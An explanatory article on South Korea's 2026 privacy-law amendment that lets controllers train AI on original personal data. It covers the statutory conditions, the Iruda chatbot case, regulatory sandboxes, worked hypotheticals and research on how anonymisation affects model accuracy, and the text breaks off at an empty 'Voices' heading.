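# South Korea's 2026 privacy law amendment on using original personal data for AI development

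## The amendment and the rules it adds to

South Korea's 2026 amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), the country's general data protection law, lets companies and public bodies develop AI with personal data that they lawfully collected for another purpose. They do not need to get new consent from the people concerned, or to first anonymise or pseudonymise the data by removing or replacing details that point to a particular person. Each use must meet three statutory conditions and be approved by the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which enforces PIPA. The National Assembly passed the amendment on 20 August 2026 (PIPC, 2026, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly*), and the government promulgated it on 8 September as Act No. 21910. The Ministry of Government Legislation changed some of the wording in between but not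 the substance, and the new rules take effect on 9 March 2027 (장, 2026, *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야*). Much of the detail will be set by an enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in what a Korean statute leaves open. The PIPC opened a draft for comment on 23 November 2026 and will take comments until 4 January 2027 (이, 2026, *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고…안전조치·심의절차 구체화*). Among other things, the draft would require users of the scheme to destroy data they no longer need (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*).

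The new Articles 28-12 to 28-15, the AI special provisions, form their own section in PIPA's third chapter. They concern original personal data, such as recordings, images and messages, that have not been anonymised or pseudonymised. News reports also call this raw data. "Development" includes improving performance, according to *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), an update from the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL), so a company can apply to refine or test an existing product as well as to build a new model. The provisions cover only new uses of data that the applicant already holds. BKL warns that collecting new data, giving data to another company and working in a regulated sector such as finance all need separate legal analysis.

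### Personal data and purpose limitation

PIPA dates from 2011 and defines personal data broadly. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text, *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), Article 2 defines personal data as information about a living individual that identifies the person directly, for instance through a name, a resident registration number or a picture. Information that does not identify anyone by itself also counts if someone could easily combine it with other information to identify a particular person. Whether that is easy depends on the time, cost and technology required. A face in street footage can therefore be personal data, and so can a chat message with enough detail.

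The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is the company, public body or individual that processes the data as part of its work. Processing includes collection, storage, editing, use and destruction, so using a recording to train a model counts as processing. Some categories of data have stricter protection. Article 23 restricts the processing of sensitive information, such as health and beliefs, and Article 24 restricts the processing of unique identification information, which means the government-issued numbers on passports, driving licences and similar documents. The Commission has nine members and sits under the Prime Minister, but Article 7 makes it independent in its data protection work.

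For AI training the rule that matters most is purpose limitation. Article 3 obliges a controller to specify why it processes personal data, to collect no more than that purpose requires, and not to use the data for anything else. Article 15(1) then lists seven grounds for collecting data at all:

- the data subject's consent
- a special provision in another statute, or a legal obligation
- the official work of a public institution
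- a contract with the data subject
- imminent danger to someone's life, body or property
- the controller's own legitimate interests, where these are manifestly superior to the data subject's rights
- urgent needs of public safety or public health

Whichever ground applies, the controller may use the data only "within the scope of the purpose of collection". Article 18(1) prohibits use beyond that scope.

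### What a company could do with data it already held

Suppose a phone company records calls to its help line to settle complaints, and later wants to train a speech recognition model on the recordings. Before the amendment, its most obvious option was to ask the callers for consent. Article 18(2) permits a new use with separate consent, which requires the company to tell each person the new purpose, the data involved, how long it will keep the data, and that they may refuse, along with any disadvantage of refusing. This is tedious for a few hundred customers and nearly impossible for years of recordings, because people change their numbers, ignore the message or say no. The resulting dataset includes only the callers who replied and agreed.

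There is also some doubt about how much this kind of consent is worth. In an online discussion the Commission held in 2026, 88% of the 1,333 participants said they had experienced repeated consent becoming a formality, and 94% thought clear notice and a right to refuse at any time mattered more than prior consent, according to 최 (2026), in *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토⋯"12월 혁신 방안 발표"*. People who join a regulator's discussion of consent forms are unlikely to be a random sample of the public. Still, the Commission is planning another bill to reduce repeated consent for ordinary personal data while keeping separate consent for sensitive information.

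The company could also look for a legal basis other than consent. Legitimate interests are a ground for collecting data and for using it within the original purpose, but they are not among the exceptions in Article 18(2), which govern a change of purpose. Five of those exceptions apply only to public institutions. Without consent, a private company can rely only on special provisions in other statutes, imminent danger to life, body or property, or urgent needs of public safety or health, and none of these fits a speech model for a help line.

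One of the exceptions for public institutions allows an institution to reuse personal data if it could not otherwise do the work that another statute assigns to it and the Commission has deliberated and approved. The AI special provisions work similarly but are open to private companies. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), published while the bills were pending, describes the Commission's decision as a substitute for consent and the whole arrangement as "an extraordinary exception".

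According to the KLRI study, the Commission accepted legitimate interests in a July 2024 guide as a possible basis for training AI on publicly available personal data, as long as the developer's interests clearly outweigh the rights of data subjects and the developer takes steps to protect both the data and those rights. Oddly, a developer that gathers strangers' public posts may therefore have a firmer legal basis than a phone company that wants to train AI on its own customers' calls. Developers said their greatest difficulty was that the legal bases other than consent were unclear, according to the same study.

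Article 15(3), which dates from 2020, falls between these two positions. It lets a controller make further use of personal data without consent within a scope "reasonably related" to the original purpose, taking into account whether the data subject suffers a disadvantage and whether the controller has taken safety measures such as encryption. Using help-line calls to improve the help line might well qualify, but using them to train a general speech model for sale to other firms probably would not. The Act does not specify how close the two purposes must be and leaves the details to the enforcement decree, so a company that relied on this provision risked the Commission later disagreeing.

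The remaining option was to change the data. Under Article 3(7), a controller should try to anonymise personal data where its purpose allows, and to pseudonymise it where anonymisation would defeat the purpose. Anonymised data can no longer identify anyone, even when combined with other information by reasonable means, and PIPA does not apply to it. Pseudonymised data cannot identify a person without additional information. For example, a hospital might replace its patients' names with codes and store the list linking them separately. Pseudonymised data remains personal data under PIPA because such a list can be used to reverse the process.

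The National Assembly created the category of pseudonymised data in a reform of 4 February 2020, listed as Act No. 16930 in KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2020). Article 28-2 lets a controller process such data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. Article 2 defines scientific research to include technological development and privately funded research, so a company's own work on an AI model can count. Article 28-4 requires safety measures, and Article 28-5 forbids processing the data in order to identify someone. Several civic groups brought constitutional challenges, arguing that the reform violated the right to self-determination of personal information (Takagi and Hyun, 2024, *Implications of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Legislation*). The 2026 amendment goes much further than the rule those groups challenged,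 because it drops the requirement to alter the data.

Pseudonymisation suits tables. In a customer spreadsheet, names and phone numbers have their own columns, so a programmer can replace them without touching the rest. In a recording, the voice itself may identify the speaker, and names, addresses and family matters turn up anywhere in the conversation. Someone has to find and remove them, and may also remove what the model was supposed to learn. The law firm Shin & Kim reports the industry's complaint that anonymised or pseudonymised video, audio and images often make it hard to reach sufficient performance. Self-driving systems are the standard example. 방 (2026), in *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과*, points out that such a system has to recognise faces and number plates, and also learn posture, small movements of drivers and pedestrians, and the position of people relative to the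 objects around them.

### The Iruda case

The Korean public saw the limits of the old rules through the chatbot Iruda, also known as Lee Luda. Scatter Lab gave it the persona of a 20-year-old college student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger less than a month after its release. In early January 2021, users complained of vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist replies. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the press coverage led the Commission to open an investigation on 12 January, which was the first application of PIPA to an AI system. Although the complaints were about the chatbot's replies, the investigation turned to the origin of its training data.

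Much of that data was private conversation. Scatter Lab had used two other apps it ran, Text At and Science of Love, to collect their users' messages on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. It used these messages to develop and operate Iruda from February 2020 to January 2021. Lee (2021) reported in *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* that there were 9.4 billion messages, belonging to some 600,000 users.

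On 28 April 2021, about a hundred days after the investigation began, the Commission found eight violations of PIPA. It imposed two financial penalties, of 55.5 million and 47.8 million won, and issued corrective orders, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The total of 103.3 million won was about $93,000 at the time, or roughly 170 won for each of the 600,000 users. That is a weak deterrent, and the reasoning behind the decision affected other companies far more than the sum did.

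Scatter Lab's apps had told users that it would use their conversations for "new service development". Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회의 '이루다' 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021) explains that the Commission held this wording too vague for users' agreement to count as lawful consent to building and running Iruda. A controller therefore could not avoid purpose limitation by stating a very broad purpose. The Commission also objected to the response database that the chatbot used in operation, because it contained KakaoTalk conversations that Scatter Lab had not pseudonymised. Shin & Kim expected the decision to create considerable legal risk for any company whose algorithms depend on large amounts of unstructured data, meaning speech, video, photographs and text without a fixed format.

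The AI special provisions do not simply legalise what Scatter Lab did. They apply only to data that the controller collected lawfully, and the Commission's findings on consent would have put that in doubt. They also require approval before the new use begins. A company in Scatter Lab's position would also have had to show that a companion chatbot served some public or social interest and that the risk to the people in the conversations was manifestly low. The low risk would have been difficult to show, because the friend or partner at the other end of a chat may never have opened either app.

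### The regulatory sandbox

Companies that needed unaltered recordings had one other option, a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox temporarily exempts a named project from specified rules, subject to conditions, so that a developer can test a product on the market while the authorities monitor it. Exemptions last two years by default and four at most, according to 방.

*AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026), a column by a patent attorney at the law firm Hwawoo, describes a sandbox designation as a conditional permit to experiment and warns against mistaking it for immunity. The designation suspends only the rules listed in the designation document, and only within the scope described there. Other duties under privacy, medical, consumer and copyright law stay in force. The company must tell users about the designation and its expiry date, and it remains liable for damage. The authorities can suspend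 the trial or revoke the designation if the company breaks the conditions or if the trial endangers people's life, health or safety.

권 gives three cases from 2026. On 6 May the Ministry of Science and ICT designated an AI-based care system for patients with severe injuries. It films in the trauma resuscitation room, where many patients arrive unconscious and cannot consent. The exemption lets the operator collect the video without prior consent, provided it asks for consent afterwards and de-identifies the video. On the same day, delivery robots were allowed to use original video to make their driving safer. The third case, on 30 July, was a service that detects voice phishing, the telephone fraud in which callers pose as officials, bank staff or relatives. On the user's own device, it compares calls with the vocal features of known criminal recordings.

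The public interest is clear in all of them, but 권 observes that the patients, pedestrians and callers never applied to take part in an experiment. In the column, 권 therefore asks the authorities to test data minimisation, access controls, retention limits and the handling of false alarms as seriously as technical performance.

The AI special provisions would also suit some of these cases better than others, and they come closest to suiting the robots. If the operator collected its street footage lawfully, using that footage to train a better driving model is the kind of reuse the Assembly wrote the amendment to allow. The trauma room project faces a problem with the filming itself, because the amendment does not by itself provide a legal basis for collecting new data. Improving the phishing detector's model could count as AI development, but checking live calls on people's phones looks more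 like running a service. Some projects will presumably still need a sandbox exemption after March 2027.

The Commission's release on the day of the vote gives two reasons for wanting more than the sandbox. One is the time limit. Exemptions expire after two to four years, which is awkward for a product that the developer hopes to sell and keep improving for much longer. 권 adds that a company should decide before the trial starts whether it will destroy or transfer the data at the end, and that the next applicant will face the same uncertainty if exemptions remain a temporary route for a few firms. The government had already acknowledged some of these problems in 2025, when it drew up standard operating guidelines for all ministries because excessive conditions, unclear measures of success and delays in revising the underlying laws kept recurring.

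The other reason is that sandbox exemptions rest on separate statutes meant to promote industry. The PIPC argues in its release that these statutes have not offered sufficient privacy safeguards for a matter so closely tied to people's rights, and it calls for a legal basis in the general data protection law, under the authority that specialises in data protection. This is a sensible argument for moving the decision to the Commission, but a weaker one for making the exception permanent, since the Assembly could have put the Commission in charge of exemptions that still expired. The case for permanence depends instead on the claim that developers will go on needing original personal data, and that anonymised or pseudonymised data will not be enough.

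## The three conditions for using original personal data

Article 28-12(1) makes each applicant prove that claim for its own project, along with two other things. In BKL's clause-by-clause account, the three conditions are:

1. Given the kind of data and its relevance to the AI, development would be difficult if the controller anonymised or pseudonymised the data. The provision mentions video, audio, images, code and text.
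2. The controller has safeguards that meet the standard in the enforcement decree.
3. The purpose includes the public interest, the protection of data subjects or third parties, or social benefit. There is also a manifestly low risk of unjustly infringing the interests of data subjects or third parties.

A company that believes it meets all three conditions still needs approval before it can start. Shin & Kim calls the scheme a "de facto permission regime" and advises companies to gather their proof before they apply.

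### "And" or "or"

The PIPC's English press release, which it labels an unofficial translation, may mislead readers who rely on it alone. It says a controller may use personal data where AI development is "difficult or substantially limited" with altered data alone, or where the use is necessary for AI development in the public interest. GRC Report's *South Korea Opens a New Route to Personal Data for AI Development* also joins these conditions with "or".

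If that were the law, a phone company could train a sales assistant on recorded complaints just because voices are hard to pseudonymise, even if only the company benefited. A ministry could train a public health model on named patients' records even if pseudonymised records would work just as well.

The "or" is almost certainly a translation error. The Korean release has "and", so development must be difficult with pseudonymised or anonymised data alone, and there must also be a recognised public or social need. 방's report of the vote, which follows the release's wording, joins the two requirements with the verb ending *-go* ("and") and adds *e hanhae* ("only where"). MLex's *South Korea creates new legal pathway for personal-data use in AI development* (2026), a summary of the official statement from the day of the vote, also has "and". Two law firms reviewed the bill itself, Shin & Kim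 in May and BKL after the vote, and both conclude that an applicant must satisfy all three conditions.

Both releases also omit the requirement that the risk of infringement be manifestly low, which may turn out to be the hardest to prove. The English release drops the word "social" as well, leaving only the public interest.

Some analysts count four conditions. Min's *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, written shortly before the final vote, lists the purpose and low-risk requirements separately, while the statute puts them in the same subparagraph. The content is the same, but Min's count makes it clearer that a project can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. For example, a model for tracking an epidemic has an obvious public purpose but could expose patients to serious harm if their records leaked.

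### Development, improvement and operation

Clients preparing AI services most often ask whether they can train AI on what users type into a service, according to the law firm column *[디엘지 law 인사이트] 개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?* (방, 2026). Some want to improve an existing product's answers, and others want to build a new product. Article 28-12(1) treats both alike because "development" includes improving performance.

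Training the chatbot Iruda on private messages was development, but drawing its replies from a database of those messages was part of running the service, which the provision does not appear to cover.

The distinction is harder to make for a system that learns continuously from its users. Shin & Kim describes the data as "previously" collected. On a strict reading, an approval would cover the conversations a company already holds but not those it collects later. A looser reading would let the company keep adding data of the same type, which would suit robots and chatbots because they generate new data every day. But once a company knows that it will train on whatever data comes in, training is one of its purposes from the start. It should then need a legal basis for training when it collects the data, and could hardly describe the training as a later change of purpose. The Commission could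 avoid this problem by setting a cut-off date, since it may attach conditions to an approval.

The provision also covers only a controller's own use of its data, which favours organisations that already hold a lot of it. For example, a hospital with a large archive of scans could apply to use them to develop a diagnostic model, but a start-up with better engineers and no scans could not simply apply to receive the hospital's.

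The hospital might still hire the start-up as a contractor. The Commission may set aside the rules on delegating processing overseas, so the Assembly evidently expected some applicants to use outside firms. The Commission may also set aside the limits on providing data to others beyond the original purpose. This is hard to reconcile with a provision that covers only use, and it gives companies some basis for arguing that an approval could cover a transfer.

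Banks and insurers must comply with financial rules as well as PIPA, and approval from the Commission does not by itself change those rules.

### Lawful collection and scraped data

An approval can allow a developer to use personal data for a new purpose, but it does not make unlawful collection lawful. This matters most for scraped data, which developers gather by automatically copying web pages.

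The starting point is the Commission's July 2024 guide on publicly available personal data. According to Shin & Kim's summary, this means personal data that anyone can lawfully access, even if the people concerned did not publish it themselves. It includes data from websites, blogs, Wikipedia, publications, broadcasts, official disclosures and Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. It excludes private conversations and material that only some people can see. Shin & Kim reports that the Commission again discussed legitimate interests as a basis for training on public personal data in its August 2025 guide on generative AI.

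A developer does not need Article 28-12 if it scrapes public pages to train a model and its legitimate interests clearly outweigh those of the people concerned, because it has not changed its purpose. The article matters when a company scraped the pages for another reason. For example, a price comparison site that copied sellers' names and customers' reviews might later want to train a language model on them. The site can apply under the article if it had a legal basis for the original copying.

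Posts that a developer copied after joining a members-only forum are not public in the guide's sense, so the developer would need another legal basis for having collected them. Without one, it cannot use the special provisions, however valuable its model would be.

It remains unclear whether "lawfully" refers to PIPA alone. A scraper may have complied with data protection law while infringing copyright or breaking a website's terms of use. Since Article 28-12 is an exception to a data protection rule, it would make sense to consider only data protection law, but the ordinary meaning of "lawfully" is wider.

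The reach of the special provisions also depends on how much an applicant has to prove about where its data came from. A robot firm can explain the source of its video, but a developer with billions of web pages cannot check each one, and some will contain leaked or stolen personal data. If the Commission demands proof for the whole collection, few developers of large language models will be able to use the special provisions for scraped text.

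There is a similar gap for old data. Article 21 of PIPA requires a controller to destroy personal data that it no longer needs, but a company may have collected its recordings lawfully in 2019 and then kept them for years longer than it should have. Read literally, "lawfully collected" covers those recordings. The Commission has good reason to refuse applications to use them, because approval could leave companies that ignored the duty to delete with the largest training sets.

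### Difficulty without original data

The word "difficult" sets a fairly low threshold. When the government announced its plans in July 2026, it used a stricter word, saying it would allow original data that is "unavoidable" for AI training (이, 2026, *정부, AI 시대 개인정보 보호·활용 체계 전면 개편…'AI 학습 특례' 도입*). Something can be difficult and still avoidable. The phrase "substantially limited" in the English release also suggests a lower threshold, at which showing that the model would be much weaker is enough to show difficulty.

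The listed data types are mainly formats that are hard to pseudonymise, which gives some guidance on what qualifies. The list is not exhaustive, so an applicant with spreadsheets can still apply, but will have more to explain. 장 advises companies to sort their datasets first, because the provision does not cover AI training data in general. A good candidate is a dataset in which pseudonymisation would damage what the model has to learn, such as people's behaviour, their surroundings or the way they speak.

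The condition refers to the particular technology under development, and the applicant describes that technology, so much depends on the description. Recordings with names and addresses removed may well be enough for a model that transcribes clear speech in a quiet office. But a company that wants to transcribe elderly callers with strong regional accents on bad lines can argue that it needs every second of audio.

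Including performance improvement makes this problem worse. Altering data nearly always removes some information, so a company could present almost any loss of accuracy as a difficulty in improving its model. If the Commission accepted that argument, this condition would exclude very little. The Commission would do better to ask how large the loss is and whether it matters for the benefit the applicant promises. For example, a slight increase in a speech model's mistakes would be a nuisance when it takes restaurant orders but could lead to deaths when it handles emergency calls.

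The obvious way to prove such a loss is to train one model on original data and another on altered data and compare them, but the applicant does not yet have permission to train on the original data. A company could instead run the comparison on recordings from volunteers who consented, or rely on results from a sandbox project or published research. Large firms will find this easier than small ones.

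It is also unclear whether the cost of altering data counts. The condition concerns the difficulty of developing AI with altered data, not the difficulty of altering it. A company that would have to pay people to redact ten million recordings has not shown that the redacted recordings would produce a poor model. But that expense could end a small developer's project, and the developer could reasonably argue that this makes development difficult. The wording better supports excluding cost, but does not quite rule out counting it.

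Finally, the condition compares original data only with anonymised and pseudonymised data, not with other substitutes such as paid actors, artificially generated data or recordings from customers who agree to take part. A developer could therefore meet the condition even if recordings from a few thousand willing customers would have been enough. The Commission might still raise these alternatives when it considers the risk to data subjects or decides how much data to allow. BKL does not list Article 3, which requires that no more personal data be collected than the purpose needs, among the rules that can be excluded.

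### Safeguards

The statute leaves most of the safeguards condition to the enforcement decree. BKL describes two options: a processing environment with technical, managerial and physical protection, or additional measures that suit the circumstances, such as a cloud environment. The cloud example matters to small developers, many of whom train models on rented computers and could not build a secure facility. 박 reports that the draft decree would also require a user of the scheme to appoint a person in charge.

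A company can largely meet this condition by spending money, but spending cannot make a trivial purpose serve the public.

### Public interest and social benefit

Any one of the listed purposes is enough. BKL and Min both write that the purpose must "include" one of them, so a company may also hope to make money from the same model. The controller's own interests can justify collecting data under Article 15, but they are not on this list, so the applicant has to name a benefit to someone else.

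"Social benefit" is the vaguest term in the provision. It presumably covers more than the public interest, or the Assembly would have had no reason to add it. BKL suggests that applicants point to user protection, safer services, lower social costs, better accessibility or stronger security, and warns against relying on technical improvement or business efficiency alone. 장 similarly advises companies not to rely on convenience. This is sensible advice for writing an application, but it doesn't establish what the Commission will accept, and a competent lawyer could fit most commercial products under one of those headings. For example, a chatbot that answers billing questions at night saves customers time, which is arguably a lower social cost.

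The Commission could give the term meaning in at least two ways. It could require that the benefit reach people other than the company's own customers, or require evidence that the benefit is substantial. The text includes neither requirement.

Counting economic growth as a social benefit would be a mistake. Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the Commission, said on the day of the vote that the special provisions belong to an era in which progress in AI leads to national competitiveness, as 방 reports. National competitiveness is a reason for having the law, but if it also counted as a social benefit under the law, every Korean AI company would automatically satisfy this part of the condition.

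### A manifestly low risk

The low-risk requirement seems to apply whichever purpose the applicant chooses, though the Korean is slightly ambiguous. Shin & Kim's Korean summary lists the public interest as item (a), and protecting data subjects or third parties and promoting social benefit as item (b), with the low-risk clause at the end of (b). A reader could attach the clause to (b) alone, which would let public-interest projects proceed at a higher risk. BKL and the English version of Shin & Kim's note both rule this out by adding "in either case". Their reading is a little strange because it leaves the division into (a) and (b) with no practical effect, but it is much more plausible than one that removes the protection from the public sector's largest projects.

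The condition is also stricter, at least on its face, than the balancing test for legitimate interests, where a strong enough reason can outweigh a moderate intrusion. Article 28-12 requires the risk to be manifestly low however great the benefit, so a cancer model that might save thousands of lives would fail if it created a moderate risk of unjust harm to the patients in the data.

The word "unjustly" may still allow the Commission to weigh a project's purpose against its risks. An intrusion that would be unjust in a project to sell shoes might be justified in one to detect cancer. If so, the purpose would count twice, first as a requirement in its own right and then as a justification for the risk. This would greatly help hospitals and rescue services, but it would also make the outcome harder to predict.

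It is also unclear whether the risk must be low before or after the applicant takes precautions, though it is almost certainly after. The statute requires applicants with more dangerous projects, such as those that process sensitive information, to provide a risk factor assessment, and 박 reports that these developers must strictly control access to the data and its use. These requirements would have little point if the projects were bound to be rejected because of their initial risk. BKL's list of relevant facts supports the same reading, since it includes retention periods and access rights as well as the type, scale and sensitivity of the data. Better security can therefore also help an applicant meet the risk requirement.

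BKL also lists the model's effect on data subjects, a risk that security cannot remove. A company could protect its training data perfectly and still use the finished model to refuse people a service or charge them more.

### A delivery robot firm

A hypothetical firm's delivery robots have filmed a city's pavements for two years. The robots need cameras to steer, and the firm keeps the video in case of accidents. It now wants to train a model to predict when a pedestrian is about to step into a robot's path.

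The firm first has to show that it filmed lawfully. Articles 25 and 25-2 of PIPA restrict the operation of cameras, with Article 25-2 covering moving ones. The firm should also be able to explain why it still has video from two years ago. If it kept the footage only for accident claims and the deadline for those claims has passed, it may already have had a duty to delete the footage.

The argument for using original footage of faces is fairly strong, because the direction of a person's gaze is a clue to where they will walk next, and blurring the face removes it. The argument is much weaker for number plates, because a robot does not need to read a plate to avoid the car. The Commission might therefore approve the use of unblurred faces but require the firm to mask the plates. Its power to attach conditions should allow this whether the legal condition applies to the footage as a whole or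 to each identifying detail. How much blurring harms such models would need to be tested.

The firm would have to meet the decree's standard for safeguards, and street video doesn't make that unusually hard. The purpose is also easy to defend, because fewer collisions would protect third parties and arguably the public at large. The sandbox exemption for delivery robots is also a precedent.

Low risk is harder to show. The same robots pass the same front doors every day, so the archive may show when a particular resident leaves home, who visits and who goes into a clinic. But the finished model only has to predict movement, which doesn't require anyone's name. If the firm bans face matching, restricts access to the archive and deletes it after training, it can make a good case that the risk is manifestly low, and it should probably get approval.

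If the firm instead wanted to use the same footage to count the people outside each shop and sell the figures to landlords, it could no longer justify the project on safety grounds. It would also struggle to explain why it needed recognisable faces to count people.

### A shop's advertising model

Suppose an online shop has the purchase histories of 500,000 customers, which it collected to deliver orders and handle returns. It wants to use them to train a model that predicts which advertisement each customer will click on.

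The shop collected the data lawfully, training the model is clearly AI development, and the shop can meet the decree's safeguards if it is willing to pay for them. But it would struggle to show that it needs original data. The purchase histories are tables, so the shop can replace each name, address and phone number with a code, and the model can still learn that people who buy tents often buy sleeping bags. The shop will have to know which customer should see which advertisement when it runs the model, but it does not need names to train it.

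The shop's purpose is also weak, because selling more serves its own interest. It could claim that customers will see fewer irrelevant advertisements, but this is close to the kind of convenience that 장 advises companies not to rely on. Advertisers are third parties and would gain from better targeting, but it is hard to argue that the model *protects* their interests.

Purchase histories may also suggest a pregnancy, an illness or a religion, and the shop would use the model on the same people whose data trained it. A customer who receives advertisements for baby clothes before telling her family she is pregnant has good reason to object, so the shop would find it hard to call that risk manifestly low.

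The application should fail because the shop neither needs original data nor has a public purpose. It would fail even under the wording of the English release, which mistakenly joins these two conditions with "or".

The case is much harder if the shop also takes orders by telephone and wants to train a voice assistant on the recordings, so that blind customers can shop without a screen. The shop now has a real argument for using original data, because accessibility is on BKL's list of social benefits and the recordings may contain little more than groceries and delivery times. But sighted customers would use the assistant too, and the shop would save on staff and probably sell more. Accessibility is enough if the purpose only has to include a social benefit, but it may not be if the Commission looks for the main purpose. The first few decisions on such projects will define "social benefit"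 more than the statute does, especially since later applicants with substantially similar projects can ask for a simplified review.

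## Evidence on training with anonymised and with original data

Korean robot developers complain that altered recordings hold their products back. 이 (2026), in *AI·로봇 혁신 막는 낡은 규제*, quotes an engineer who says that a care robot has to learn from eyebrows, the corners of the mouth, gaze and voice, and that blurred video and distorted voices limit its precision. Asia Business Daily's *Delivery Robots to Train With Unaltered Footage, Boosting Autonomous Driving Safety* reported that original footage was expected to make delivery robots significantly safer and more precise. Neither article gives a measurement. Researchers have measured how altered data affects many other models, and the effect depends heavily on what the model has to learn.

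Most of the experiments on images have the same design. Researchers make an altered copy of a public dataset, train one model on the original images and another on the altered ones, and test both on original images, because a robot on the street will see unaltered faces. To alter the images, they blur people, mask them with a flat patch of colour, or replace their faces or bodies with synthetic ones from a generative model. Researchers usually call all of these methods anonymisation, but PIPA's definition is stricter. A picture with a blurred face may not meet it if a neighbour can still recognise the person by their coat.

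### Faces in street scenes

Blurring faces has little effect on a model's accuracy when the model is learning about something else. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, obscured the faces in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train models to name objects. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0%. Models trained on the obscured photographs also did as well as those trained on the originals when adapted to four other tasks, including scene recognition and object detection. Most ImageNet categories are not people, so many of the faces belonged to bystanders.

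In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) tested tasks closer to those of a delivery robot. They trained models to find and outline people in two sets of driving scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They also trained a model to locate joints and points on the face in COCO, a set of everyday photographs. The table gives the models' average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of its targets with fewer false alarms.

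| Dataset and task | Original images | Blurred faces | Synthetic faces | Blurred bodies | Synthetic bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, outlining people | 35.0 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| BDD100K, outlining people | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| COCO, locating joints and facial points | 65.2 | 53.5 | 60.6 | 4.4 | 15.6 |

Altering faces made no significant difference in the driving scenes, where it changed very little of the training data. Most objects in these scenes cover less than 1% of the image, and an automatic detector found a face on only 687 of the 9,954 people in BDD100K.

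Later work on street images found similar results. *R-LiViT* (2025), which presents a dataset from roadside cameras, compares three detectors after training on original and on anonymised images. One detector scored 37.65 for finding people when trained on original images and 37.55 when trained on anonymised ones. Another scored 34.59 and 34.67. The third scored about 0.6 points lower with anonymised images, but its scores varied by more than that between repeated runs on the original images. *Fast & Efficient Normalizing Flows and Applications of Image Generative Models* (2025), which introduces a dataset of Indian city streets, also found minimal differences between models trained on real and on anonymised faces.

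However, Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher's *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) summarises a 2022 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues altered faces and number plates in the Cityscapes dataset. Every method except synthetic replacement made models significantly worse at recognising people, while vehicle detection hardly changed.

A firm whose robots only need to detect pedestrians and cars will therefore find it hard to show that it needs original faces, and even harder to show that it needs original number plates. If blurring does reduce performance, replacing real faces with synthetic ones may avoid most of the loss.

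### Poses, expressions and whole bodies

The loss is much larger when faces are bigger and the model has to learn more about the person. In the COCO experiment, blurring faces lowered the score by 11.7 points, and using synthetic faces lowered it by 4.6. Hukkelås and Lindseth suspect that a model trained on blurred faces learns to treat blur as a sign of a person, which doesn't help with people whose faces are clear. They saw a similar drop when they trained a model to outline people in COCO, so the size and number of the faces probably matter more than the task.

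Altering whole bodies reduces performance far more. A model trained on blurred bodies could hardly find pedestrians. Synthetic bodies helped, but the generator often produced unnatural people who did not fit the scene. Adjusting the colours of the synthetic bodies to match their surroundings raised the Cityscapes score only from 20.3 to 21.5. Results also vary with the model and the method. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that training on bodies from the same family of generators lowered a detector's precision, but that a different model, which labels each part of an image, performed slightly better when trained on blurred people.

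How much a developer loses may therefore depend on how much of a person the law requires it to hide. Hukkelås and Lindseth warn that clothing, body shape and gait can identify someone whose face is hidden, and that none of the methods they tested guarantees privacy. Most developers of driving systems will have a weak case for using the originals if the Commission accepts that blurring faces and plates is enough to pseudonymise street footage, but a strong one if it requires them to hide whole bodies. A developer could hardly argue that face blurring leaves people identifiable while using the small loss from face blurring as the measure of difficulty.

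Synthetic replacement has improved since 2023. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, describe a system that estimates which way each head is turned and generates a new head in the same position. They ran an existing pose model on original, blurred and synthetic versions of their own street recordings and measured how closely its estimates on the altered images matched those on the originals. The agreement score for points on the head was 22.1 with blurring and 69.7 with synthetic heads. The typical error in head direction fell from 5.4 to 3.3 degrees.

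These results weaken the argument that a pedestrian model needs real faces to predict where people are about to walk. They don't settle it, because the researchers tested an existing model on altered images and did not train a new one. They also measured head direction but not gaze, and did not test whether the synthetic faces kept the original expressions. A synthetic face could keep the tilt of the head but change the smile, so the engineer's claim about care robots is plausible but untested.

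The alteration that does least harm to the model may also leave people recognisable, so accuracy figures mean little without a test for this. Buettner and colleagues reproduced an older face replacement method that kept poses almost intact, scoring 90.4 for points on the head. But face recognition software could still match 64.9% of its altered faces to the originals, compared with 6.2% for the new system and 4.0% for blurring. The older method had missed some faces entirely and left many of the others recognisable.

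Chen and colleagues studied an image search system that the criminal police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg use to compare suspicious identity documents with earlier cases. Data protection law requires the police to anonymise closed cases before storing them. The researchers trained versions of the search model on original and on altered images, then searched anonymised collections. The models trained on original images gave results closest to those from before anonymisation. However, the researchers had defined the correct results as whatever the original model found in unaltered images, which favoured that model. The finding is still relevant to the Korean law because it suggests that a developer may need original data for training even if the finished system only handles altered data.

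### Voices

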